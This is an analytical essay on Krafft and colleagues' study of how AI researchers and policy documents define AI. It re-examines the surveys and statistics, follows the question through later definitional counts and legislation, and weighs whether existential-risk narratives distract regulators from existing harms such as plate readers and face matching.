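# Defining AI in policy versus practice: Krafft et al. on the gap between researchers' and policymakers' definitions

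## The question the paper asked and how it sorted definitions of AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues studied how AI researchers and policy documents define artificial intelligence. They found that researchers lean towards definitions based on what a system does, such as turning data into a prediction or a decision, while policy documents lean towards definitions that compare machines with people. They argued that this difference matters for regulation. Software that matches faces or reads number plates is already in use and can do damage, but few people would call it humanlike. A rule written with humanlike machines in mind may therefore miss such software and cover systems that nobody has built yet instead.

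P. M. Krafft, Meg Young, Michael Katell, Karen Huang and Ghislain Bugingo wrote "Defining AI in Policy versus Practice." It was a University of Washington project, although by publication Krafft was at the Oxford Internet Institute and Huang at Harvard. They posted the paper online in December 2019 and presented it in New York in February 2020 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

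The conference programme, AIES's *Paper session 7* (2020), still has an earlier title and a more cautious abstract. In that abstract, researchers "tend to favor" definitions by technical function, and regulatory efforts "may emphasize" future technologies over present problems. The published abstract drops "tend to" and changes "emphasize" to "overemphasize". The older wording fits the numbers better, because about two thirds of the researchers preferred definitions by function and 57% of the policy definitions stressed likeness to humans.

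### Why a law needs a definition that officials can apply

A law on AI creates duties, such as reporting a system, auditing it, or asking a council's permission before buying it. Someone then has to decide which of a city's or company's software systems the law covers. That person usually didn't write the law and is seldom a computer scientist. If the definition doesn't settle the matter, they have to guess, and a system can escape oversight because nobody there thinks of it as AI. Three of the paper's authors had already seen this in Seattle, where city employees did not regard automated licence plate readers (ALPRs, camera systems that read number plates and check them against lists) as AI.

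Krafft and colleagues call a definition "policy-facing" if officials can apply it when they carry out a law. A definition might capture something deep about intelligence and still be no use to a procurement officer reviewing software licences. The researchers point to a similar difficulty in international talks on autonomous weapons, where governments have struggled to agree on rules partly because they cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

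Krafft and colleagues gave two examples of definitions that fail. *AI4People* (2018), by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, the work of a European committee of twelve experts, describes AI as "a resource [that] can hugely enhance human agency", which is also true of a car or a library. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of guidelines from the engineers' professional body IEEE, refers to systems "designed to reduce the necessity for human intervention", which would include a dishwasher. Krafft and colleagues objected that such definitions are too ambiguous for regulators to apply and misjudge what AI can currently do. The ambiguity is clear, but the misjudgement is harder to see because neither phrase describes a particular ability.

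Neither phrase was originally a definition, though. Floridi and colleagues were describing the opportunities AI offers when they wrote that "such a resource", at the service of human intelligence, can enhance what people are able to do. The IEEE sentence opens the statement of purpose in the guidelines' first edition, and its subject is "autonomous and intelligent technical systems", a label the drafters preferred to "AI" (they wrote of "so-called 'Artificial Intelligence'"). Krafft and colleagues inserted "[that]" into each quotation, which makes a remark about the technology look like a definition of it. This weakens the examples more than the underlying complaint. The introduction to *AI4People* does call AI "a new form of smart agency", which is closer to a definition but would not help the procurement officer either.

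### Russell and Norvig's typology

Krafft and colleagues needed a single scheme to compare researchers' answers with policy documents. They took it from the standard textbook in the field, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who had sorted the definitions of AI in eight textbooks from 1978 to 1993 along two lines. A definition can concern how a machine thinks or how it behaves, and it can hold the machine to a human standard or to an ideal of being rational or correct. Krafft and colleagues illustrated each of the four combinations with a definition from a real organisation.

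| | Thinking | Behaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | The machine processes information the way people do. Deutsche Telekom: "The imitation of human intelligence processes by machines" | The machine does what people do, by whatever means. Alan Turing Institute: making computers do "things that require intelligence when done by humans" |
| **Ideal** | The machine reasons correctly, by the rules of logic or statistics. Google: "computer programming that learns and adapts" | The machine accomplishes its tasks or goals. European Commission: systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals" |

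A chess program shows how the cells differ. Under a human-thinking definition, the program is AI if it chooses moves the way a player does, by recognising familiar patterns and closely examining two or three candidates. A psychologist could check this by comparing its mistakes with those of human players. A program that searches millions of positions a second would not qualify. It does qualify under a human-behaviour definition, because playing chess takes intelligence when a person does it. The method doesn't matter under this definition, so even a program that follows a list of hard-wired rules counts as AI.

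Under an ideal-thinking definition, a chess program has to infer the best move correctly from the rules and the position. Under an ideal-behaviour definition, it only has to achieve its goal of winning, even if its moves look strange to a grandmaster.

An ordinary chess engine therefore counts as AI in three of the grid's four cells. The grid sorts definitions rather than machines, so two people can prefer different cells and still agree about almost every product on the market. The Turing Institute's definition compares machines with humans, but it also covers existing technology as old as the chess programs of the 1960s.

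Krafft and colleagues mainly compare the top row with the bottom row. The top row holds human-comparison definitions, which call a system AI because it thinks or behaves like a person. The bottom row holds what can be called functional definitions, which go by what a system does, such as turning inputs into predictions or decisions that serve a goal. Krafft and colleagues count "ideal thinking" as functional, though the name fits a little awkwardly because "ideal thinking" concerns how a program reasons as well as what comes out. Some definitions don't fit cleanly in one row. People learn and adapt too, so a reader could fairly move Google's definition up a row. The full version of the Commission's definition refers to "intelligent behaviour" but doesn't define "intelligent", the hardest word in it.

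### Why researchers never settled on a definition

Defining AI by comparison with humans goes back to the field's founders. John McCarthy proposed the name "artificial intelligence" for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *John McCarthy* (2024), the founding proposal set the goal of building a machine whose conduct people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". This defines AI by human behaviour and is very nearly the Turing Institute's definition.

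Some researchers have thought the field is better off without an agreed definition. Krafft and colleagues quote a remark that the lack of one has probably helped AI to grow, and credit it to Philip Agre, a computer scientist turned social scientist. The remark actually comes from AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report by a Stanford University study panel. The panel thought that people in AI work from a rough sense of direction and an urge to "get on with it".

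Agre (1997) took a much less favourable view of vagueness. Agre, who had a doctorate from MIT's AI laboratory, was writing about the field's technical vocabulary, not about the word "AI". A term such as "planning" has an exact meaning inside a program and a very loose one outside it, where almost any orderly behaviour can count as following a plan. Agre argued that this looseness helped the field spread, because researchers could carry a method from story-telling to engineering design to medical diagnosis and the method would look widely applicable. But it also made the field worse at questioning itself. When someone proposes that people mostly don't live by plans, AI researchers can hardly make sense of the idea, because they already use "planning" to describe everything people do.

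The Stanford panel did recommend a definition, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, that describes intelligence as what lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". The panel acknowledged that this functional definition puts thermostats and pocket calculators on the same spectrum as human brains, with differences in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. A researcher can accept that breadth, but a legislator who adopted the definition would have to specify where on the spectrum the law begins to apply.

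People also tend to stop calling a technology AI once it works. Krafft and colleagues quote McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The attribution is shaky, because O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, could trace the remark no further back than October 2011, when the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer credited it to McCarthy, who had just died. The idea is much older. In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is the name for all the problems that nobody yet knows how to "solve properly by computer". O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics, such as factorising polynomials or integrating a function by machine, which was an early goal of AI research until the programs were good enough and people classed it as algorithm design.

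If "AI" means whatever computers can't yet do properly, regulators have a problem, because systems stop counting as AI once they are in use. Licence plate readers, for example, depend on optical character recognition, which most people now know as a feature of office scanners. If an official doesn't think of a plate reader as AI, the reason may be that the technology is too familiar, rather than that they expect AI to be humanlike.

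What researchers build is a separate matter from how they define the field, and Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, tried to count it. Latanya Sweeney, then at Carnegie Mellon University, went through 996 works in the bibliography of Russell and Norvig's textbook and classified them by the same typology. Of these, 987 pursued ideal thinking or behaviour. Only 27 fitted the description that Sweeney considered the most common expectation of AI, machines that behave like humans. (The two counts add up to more than 996, so at least 18 works belong to both.)

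The result is too lopsided for a small error to reverse, but the sample is skewed. Russell and Norvig organise their book around the rational agent, a system that acts to achieve the best expected outcome, and authors tend to cite work that suits their approach. Sweeney also found that textbooks published only a few years apart had few references in common, so another bibliography might have given a different figure. The count still supports the conclusion that the field was inconsistent, with researchers mostly working on one kind of AI while some of them described AI as another. Seventeen years later, Krafft and colleagues placed the divide between researchers and policy documents instead.

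The disagreement over how to define AI has continued. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2025 that a university colleague who mentions "artificial intelligence" is almost certainly talking about generative AI, which produces text and images. People answering a survey in 2019 would not have meant that.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article that appeared as a preprint in January. She denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies, now or at any time since 1956. Her examples of what goes by the name include programs that predict the shape of proteins, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of the same face, or generate text. She considers it a sales technique to put them under one word, because this suggests that a single flexible thing can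 do all of them. Bender thinks general definitions fail because they rely on a vague likeness to humans. They leave unclear whether a system must do anything people can do or only something that previously only people could do, and which abilities count as things people can do.

Bender overstates how separate these systems are. A single large language model now translates, writes software and answers questions about photographs, so "purpose-built" no longer describes a good part of the list. Bender's point about definitions still holds, but it only partly supports Krafft and colleagues. It supports their distrust of comparisons with humans, but someone who followed Bender's advice to define the specific technology under discussion, for the purpose at hand, would regulate face matching or plate reading by name and leave "AI" out of the statute.

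### The claims to be tested

Krafft and colleagues' case depends on three claims. The first is that researchers favour different definitions of AI from those used in policy documents. The second is that this gap may misdirect regulation by drawing attention to hypothetical systems and away from existing harms, such as discrimination by face-matching software. Third, they propose that a functional definition would help, such as the one the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019. They tested the first claim with surveys and a reading of policy documents. They did not measure whether the gap had misdirected any regulator, and they did not test the OECD definition with officials.

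## How the gap was measured, and how large it was

### Two surveys of researchers

Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice, in May and July 2019. The first survey, with 98 researchers in the final sample, began by asking about six technologies. Respondents saw a picture and a short description of each, in random order, and rated on a seven-point scale whether it was "an artificial intelligence (A.I.)-based technology". The survey gave them no definition of AI. Four technologies came from the earlier research in Seattle: licence plate readers, binoculars, thermal cameras, and booking-photo comparison software, which compares a picture of a suspect with the county jail's photographs. The other two were Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

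Researchers largely agreed about five of the six technologies. Most considered Siri (93%), plate readers (80%) and booking-photo software (74%) to be AI-based. Only 11% said the same of thermal cameras, and nobody did of binoculars. They were more divided on the Roomba, which 60% considered AI-based. The term "AI-based" is broad, since a product needs only one AI component to qualify. The descriptions may also have raised the percentages, because respondents read that Siri "adapts" to its users and that Roombas are autonomous. Even so, a clear majority considered plate readers AI-based, whereas city employees in Seattle had not thought of them as AI. Krafft and colleagues didn't show the same pictures and wording to any officials, so nobody knows how far apart the two groups would be on the same question.

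The survey then invited respondents to write their own definition of AI, and 18 did. Two coauthors classified these definitions using Russell and Norvig's typology and put 72% in the "ideal" row, which makes them functional definitions.

Eighteen volunteers are a small sample, so the second survey asked 86 researchers directly. They saw four definitions, one for each cell of the typology, and 65% chose one of the two functional ones as the best. When asked which of the four approaches was most important for characterising AI, 66% chose a functional approach. The same people answered both questions, so the results aren't independent. But the second question avoids one problem with the first, which is that the sample definitions differed in quality as well as type, so a researcher might have picked one simply because it was better drafted.

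Respondents came from two large international AI mailing lists and from lists at a few universities. About 200 people opened each survey and a little over half finished it. Krafft and colleagues kept only those who called themselves AI researchers or had published at one of five leading conferences. Of the respondents, 68% reported extensive experience in AI research or development, and 22% had published at NeurIPS, one of the five.

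To see whether their samples were representative, Krafft and colleagues compared them with estimates for the field. Women made up 25% of the first sample and 21% of the second, against an estimated 15–20% of people publishing in AI. The ethnic mix also roughly matched. This check is weak because a sample can match the field in gender and ethnicity and still have too many people with strong opinions about what counts as AI, who are presumably the most likely to open a survey about it.

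Krafft et al. also repeated both surveys with "snowball" samples of 108 and 44 researchers, recruited through social media, colleagues and respondents who passed the link on. The results pointed in the same direction, but the paper gives them only as bar charts, without percentages. The repeats help check whether the mailing lists skewed the original results, but are less useful for ruling out the possibility that people in the authors' networks share the authors' view of AI.

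### Forty policy documents

Policymakers are harder to reach than researchers, so Krafft and colleagues read published documents instead of interviewing anyone. They started from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research organisation. In July 2019 it held 83 documents from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. They took the English-language documents with artificial intelligence in the title, which came to 40, and searched each one for a definition. (They may have applied the title rule loosely. One definition they quote is from a House of Commons committee report called *Algorithms in decision-making*.)

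Three of the authors then coded the definitions independently. One worked in AI, one in science and technology studies, and one in information policy and ethics. They assigned each definition to the cell of the typology that it emphasised most. At least two of the three agreed in all but two cases.

Fifteen documents, or 38%, made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the other documents, 57% emphasised a comparison with humans. The Commons committee, for example, described software meant "to simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification". Microsoft wrote of systems "capable of learning from experience, much as people do".

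Sorting definitions takes judgement, so Krafft and colleagues added a mechanical check by counting how many definitions contained the word "human". The table shows the results side by side.

| | Researchers | Policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Coders judged the definition human-comparison | 28% of 18 | 57% |
| Definition contains the word "human" | 28% of 18 | 62% |
| Chose a human-comparison definition from four examples | 35% of 86 | not asked |
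| Chose a human-comparison approach as most important | 34% of 86 | not asked |

### Whether chance could explain it

Krafft and colleagues published percentages and no significance test, but readers can reconstruct most of the counts. Among 18 researchers, 72% must be 13. Of the 40 documents, 15 had no definition, which leaves 25, but no whole number out of 25 rounds to 57%. Excluding the two cases on which the coders couldn't form a majority leaves 23, and 13 of 23 rounds to 57%.

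On those reconstructed counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. So if there were no real difference between the groups, samples of this size would still show a gap at least this wide about one time in nine. The usual threshold is one in twenty. (The 57% also fits 12 of 21, and the p-value is again about 0.11.)

The second survey strengthens the comparison only slightly. If 65% of 86 means 56 researchers, comparing them with the same 23 documents gives a p-value of about 0.09. The small number of documents limits the test, however many researchers are surveyed.

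The second survey makes the result for researchers fairly secure. If researchers in general were evenly divided, a random sample of 86 would split as unevenly as 56 to 30 less than once in a hundred tries. The result for policy documents is much less secure. They split 13 to 10, and the majority would have reversed if the coders had classified two of the thirteen differently. Most of the definitional gap comes from researchers leaning one way, while the policy documents were nearly balanced.

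The keyword check comes closest to the usual significance threshold, with a p-value of about 0.05 if 62% means 13 of 21, but it is also the crudest measure. It would count the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" as a comparison with humans, although the phrase only specifies who sets the goals. It would also count the two definitions that Krafft and colleagues criticise in their introduction, which mention "human agency" and "human intervention" but don't compare machines with people. And it can miss real comparisons, such as Microsoft's "much as people do", if the rest of the definition doesn't contain the word "human". The check seems more likely to inflate the policy figure than to shrink it, since policy documents have many reasons to mention humans.

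Still, the written definitions, the second survey, the snowball samples and the keyword check all show a difference in the same direction. This evidence partly overlaps, since the keyword check uses the same definitions as the coding. A modest difference in 2019 is more likely than no difference, but its size is very uncertain.

### What the categories measured

The two people who coded the researchers' definitions initially agreed on only 10 of the 18 (56%) and settled the rest by discussion. That is low for a result that depends on the coding. Some of the disagreements may have been only about thinking versus behaving, which wouldn't affect the comparison between human and functional definitions, but Krafft and colleagues don't separate these from the disagreements that would. They also don't describe any attempt to hide from the coders whether a definition came from a researcher or a policy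 document.

Agreement on the policy documents was 95%, but the standard was easier to meet. A case counted as agreement if any two of the three coders chose the same label, which would happen about 62% of the time if they picked among four labels at random. Fifteen of the 40 documents also had no definition, which left little to disagree about.

The definitions were hard to classify partly because many belong in more than one cell. The Commons committee's definition begins with "a set of statistical tools and algorithms" and mentions human behaviour only later. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, listed all four of Russell and Norvig's types as its definition, so the coders had to choose a "most pronounced" emphasis where there was none.

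The figures of 72% and 65% also combine researchers who define AI by correct reasoning with those who define it by getting a task done. Only the second definition concerns function in the sense that would help an official decide whether a law covers a plate reader.

Some researchers who prefer to define AI by comparison with humans also seem to recognise ordinary software as AI. In the first survey, 80% of respondents called plate readers AI-based, and in the second, only 65% preferred a functional definition. If the two samples were alike, at least 15% of researchers would compare AI with humans when defining it and also count a plate reader as AI.

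### Whose definitions the documents contained

The paper's abstract refers to "policy-makers", but the sample contained ethics guidelines and similar documents, not statutes. Krafft and colleagues justify the choice by saying that policymakers consult and produce such documents when they draft regulation. That is reasonable, but governments write only a minority of them. Jobin and colleagues (2019) collected 84 such documents in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. Private companies had issued 19 of them, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental bodies 8.

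The examples Krafft and colleagues use to illustrate the typology show why this matters. Their two human-comparison definitions come from Deutsche Telekom, a telephone company, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. The only example from a body that proposes laws, the European Commission, is functional. Microsoft's "much as people do" comes from a book they credit to Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, a computer scientist who then led its AI research, so an AI researcher was partly responsible for a definition on the policy side.

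The study compares researchers' private survey answers with public statements from a mixture of other groups, so the difference may have as much to do with audience as with profession. People explaining AI to the public naturally compare it with something familiar, but they might answer more technically in a survey sent to an AI mailing list. A better test would have given officials and researchers the same questionnaire, or compared policy documents with what researchers write for general readers.

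### Later counts

No later study appears to have repeated the whole comparison. The closest count on the policy side is in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Paul Weitzel, a legal scholar at the University of Nebraska. He collected 100 laws, bills, strategies and international declarations from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and coded the wording of every definition. Thirty-two of the documents had no definition, a slightly smaller share than in 2019. Of the 68 that defined AI, 36 (53%) mentioned mimicking humans, close to the earlier 57%.

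The two figures measure slightly different things. Weitzel let a definition count under several headings, so the 53% includes some that also describe what a system does. More definitions mentioned a system's outputs (42) than mentioned humans. Singapore's 2020 framework mentions both, referring to technologies that "simulate human traits" and then to the predictions, recommendations or classifications they may produce. Krafft and colleagues had quoted the "human traits" phrase from the 2019 draft as an example of comparison with humans.

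Weitzel also included definitions that describe systems as "acting intelligently". Krafft and colleagues treated similar wording from the European Commission as functional. Estonia, Lithuania and the Netherlands based their definitions on the Commission's. If Weitzel counted those three as mimicking humans, removing them would leave 33 of 68, or 49%. Weitzel was the only coder, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. About half of the policy definitions still compared AI with humans, roughly the same share as in 2019.

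Definitions in legislation are different. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, found in a 2026 handbook of legal definitions that existing and proposed laws almost always borrow from one of four families of definition. These derive from an American defence act passed in 2018, the OECD definition, an American bill on automated decision systems, and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Only the defence act's definition depends much on comparison with humans. It covers systems designed "to think or act like a human" but also systems "designed to act rationally", so it covers both rows of the typology.

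Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They reviewed more than 80 official, standards and policy documents and traced most regulatory and standards definitions to a few sources, chiefly the OECD's work and Russell and Norvig's textbook. If they are right, many legislators now borrow, directly or indirectly, from the book that taught researchers to talk about rational agents. Sun and colleagues sorted definitions by other criteria, such as whether a "model" is a trained object or a representation of something, so they report no percentage comparable to the 57%.

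There is even less evidence on researchers. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025, asking which criteria were relevant to the word "intelligence". Respondents chose generalisation most often (86%), followed by adaptability and reasoning (83% each). Only 55% chose achieving goals, the criterion nearest to Russell and Norvig's "ideal behaviour".

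The survey can't show whether researchers have moved away from functional definitions. Respondents could tick as many criteria as they liked, and likeness to humans wasn't on the list. Both people and machines can generalise and adapt, so someone who ticked those boxes might favour either row of the typology. The question was also about intelligence, which many of these researchers distinguish from AI as a field. Only 29% thought that current language systems were intelligent, and 16% said that building intelligent systems was a goal of their research. The surveys from 2019 are still the best evidence of how AI researchers define AI itself, but they predate ChatGPT by more than three years.

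## Do humanlike definitions turn regulation away from existing harms?

According to one argument, definitions that compare machines with people misdirect regulation because they fit future systems better than present ones. Officials who use these definitions would overlook software already in use, so regulation would prioritise future risks over existing harms.

Krafft and colleagues wrote that the last step "may" happen, but they did not test it. They coded only the definitions in the forty documents they collected. They could have begun a test by comparing how much those documents discuss future risks. If human-comparison definitions draw attention to the future, the documents that use them should discuss future risks more than the others do.

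### Does a plate reader count as humanlike?

Krafft et al. give two examples of definitions that compare AI to humans. The Alan Turing Institute's is making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. This arguably covers a number plate reader, because a police officer doing the same job would have to pick out the plate on a moving car, read it, and remember whether it was on a list of stolen vehicles. Matching a blurred photograph against thousands of jail portraits is a stronger case, because it is harder to dismiss as clerical work that takes little intelligence. Deutsche Telekom's definition, the imitation of human intelligence processes, fits plate readers less well, because software can recognise characters without reading the way people do.

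Section 238(g) of the American defence act for fiscal 2019 is a harder test because it refers to humans more than most legal definitions do. It lists five kinds of AI, and a system has to fit only one. The first is systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data. The second is systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". The other three are systems designed to think or act like a human, such as neural networks; techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task; and systems designed to act rationally.

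The comparisons with humans in this definition bring deployed software into its scope. A license plate reader qualifies because it does a job that needs humanlike perception. Face-matching software that runs on a neural network qualifies as something designed to think or act like a human, even if it barely resembles one.

The White House budget office used section 238(g)'s definition of AI in memorandum M-24-10, its March 2024 guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum listed licence plate readers and facial matching among the police uses that agencies should presume to affect people's rights. (The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025.) So a definition full of comparisons with humans did not stop officials from regulating the systems that Krafft and colleagues worried about. The list of uses was probably the main reason, though, because it meant agencies did not have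 to reason from the definition.

Other definitions compare a machine with a whole person rather than with a person doing one job. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with such a definition in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Plate readers fall far short of that standard, so Krafft and colleagues' worry about narrow software applies to definitions like this one, although the sponsors weren't trying to regulate plate readers.

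### What is still hypothetical

In 2019 a system that matched people across a broad range of tasks was plainly hypothetical, but that is no longer so clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In the 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

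The models did worse where the work needed judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether today's best systems "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

The choice between "match" and "exceed" matters more than it would have in 2019, because a ban on systems that match people might apply to a product already on sale, while a ban on those that exceed people leaves more room for dispute. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, three weeks after announcing it, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described its target as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’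 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) used the same verb.

The bill would also cover present systems by banning any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed out that the first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but this part of the argument relies only on the bill's text and the sponsors' description of current models.

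Schlangen objects that the law would cover existing technology, which is almost the reverse of Krafft and colleagues' complaint that regulation would miss it. The precursor traits are also functional, because they describe what a system can do, such as help someone design a chemical weapon or modify its own functions. The sponsors chose these traits to prevent a future catastrophe, so a functional definition can serve a law about future risks just as well as one about present harms.

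People who worry about such catastrophes don't need a humanlike definition either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of technical research on extinction risk, argues that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human level or being general. On that view, someone could define AI entirely by function and still make extinction the top priority.

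### What Seattle's employees overlooked

The evidence that officials overlook deployed AI comes mainly from Seattle. In September 2017 the city council passed an ordinance requiring city departments to describe their surveillance technologies in detail and get the council's approval. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, studied the ordinance alongside efforts in five other cities to find lessons for regulating algorithms. They found notable cases in which government employees did not recognise that technologies covered by the ordinance relied on algorithms or machine learning. Krafft and colleagues took two examples from this research, plate readers and booking-photo comparison software, both of which most AI researchers in their own survey considered AI-based.

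A humanlike idea of AI might explain this, but the Seattle study doesn't show that it does. Krafft and colleagues report that employees did not class the two systems as "AI or machine learning". Someone who reserves "AI" for humanlike machines could still recognise a plate reader as machine learning, since that term refers to a technique. The fact that employees used neither label suggests that they didn't know how the products worked, or had never had a reason to ask. Familiarity may also have played a part, as character recognition is an old technology. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking officials to define AI, telling half of them how a plate reader works, and then asking everyone whether it is AI, but nobody appears to have done this.

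Seattle also regulated plate readers even though the employees didn't recognize them as AI. The city's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists the police department's plate readers among the technologies reviewed under the ordinance, and the council approved the final reports. The review of the patrol cars' readers is more than 350 pages long, including appendices.

Plate readers came under scrutiny again in 2026. Axios' *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026) reported that Mayor Katie Wilson halted their use in mid-March, before a new state law took effect. The controversy was about surveillance and privacy, including federal agencies' access to sensitive information. Residents and community groups asked the city to shut the cameras down permanently. That demand went further than most AI laws would support, and it didn't depend on anyone calling the cameras AI.

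The label can still matter because it affects which questions officials ask. A privacy review tends to focus on who can see the data and how long the police keep it. A review of the algorithm would also cover how often it misreads a plate and whether an officer checks the result before stopping a driver. Young and colleagues recommended that laws distinguish more finely between types of information system, and that cities add risk-assessment tools to reveal the algorithmic parts. The employees' mistake would matter more in a city with an AI law but no surveillance law, where a plate reader that nobody recognised as AI might get no review.

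### Do future risks crowd out existing harms?

Regulation can favour future risks at the expense of existing harms only if attention to the risks reduces attention to the harms. Krafft and colleagues approached this indirectly by asking researchers in their first survey which social issues were relevant to AI research and development. Most agreed that oppression and discrimination (83%) and economic inequality (82%) were relevant, but only 42% said the same of an existential threat to humanity. Krafft and colleagues associated the first two issues with existing technology and the third with humanlike AI.

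These ratings show what researchers considered relevant in 2019, but they can't show that policymakers had different priorities, because no policymakers answered the question. Respondents also didn't have to choose between issues. To check that the public cared about all three, Krafft and colleagues collected 300 tweets. Of the 172 that were about AI, eight mentioned existential risk, seven discrimination and six inequality. These numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that existential risk was taking attention away from the other two issues.

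A larger survey found that researchers worried about both kinds of risk. In late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. The questions differ too much from those asked in 2019 to establish a trend.

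The closest test of crowding out is a set of three online experiments on the public, reported in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much impact they would have, though not every study used all three measures.

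Headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First study (3,000 people) | Second study (3,000) | Third study (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
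| Their likelihood (ten-point scale) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (ten-point scale) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the idea of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.051), and in the larger third study the estimate was in the opposite direction. The increase of 0.18 was significant, so in that study people who read about extinction became more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm. Across the groups in the third study, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

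The experiment is evidence against a simple version of crowding out, in which frightening stories make people care less about discrimination or job losses. But participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a legislature must divide limited time and staff among risks. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, while an official might spend years among people who talk mostly about one kind of risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

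Hoes and Gilardi also varied the risks people read about rather than the definition of AI, so their experiment doesn't test what matters most to Krafft and colleagues, which is whether the definition draws attention away from existing harms. Research on metaphors gives a rough idea of how strong that effect might be. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes a 2011 study in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". The "virus" readers gave more weight to policies like those used in public health, but a majority still preferred law and order. If definitions of AI work similarly, they could change a close decision without determining the agenda.

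### What policymakers have addressed

The ethics guidelines of 2019 don't seem preoccupied with the distant future. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 73 included transparency, the most common principle, 68 included justice and fairness, and 47 included privacy. Someone worried about face matching or hiring software would ask for most of these principles, though they can also apply to future systems.

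Legislators have also acted on existing harms. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, the month of Krafft and colleagues' first survey. New York City's law on hiring software and much of the EU's AI Act also deal with systems in use. American state laws on catastrophic risk came later. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The act defines an AI model functionally, as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The Sanders-Casar bill, which compares AI to human cognition, has not become law.

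This record is hard to reconcile with strong crowding out, but weaker crowding out remains possible, because nobody can count the discrimination laws that legislators might have passed if they had spent less time on extinction. At least some legislators saw that this could happen. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a commentary on global AI governance, cites the British House of Lords, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

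### The dispute over near-term and long-term risks

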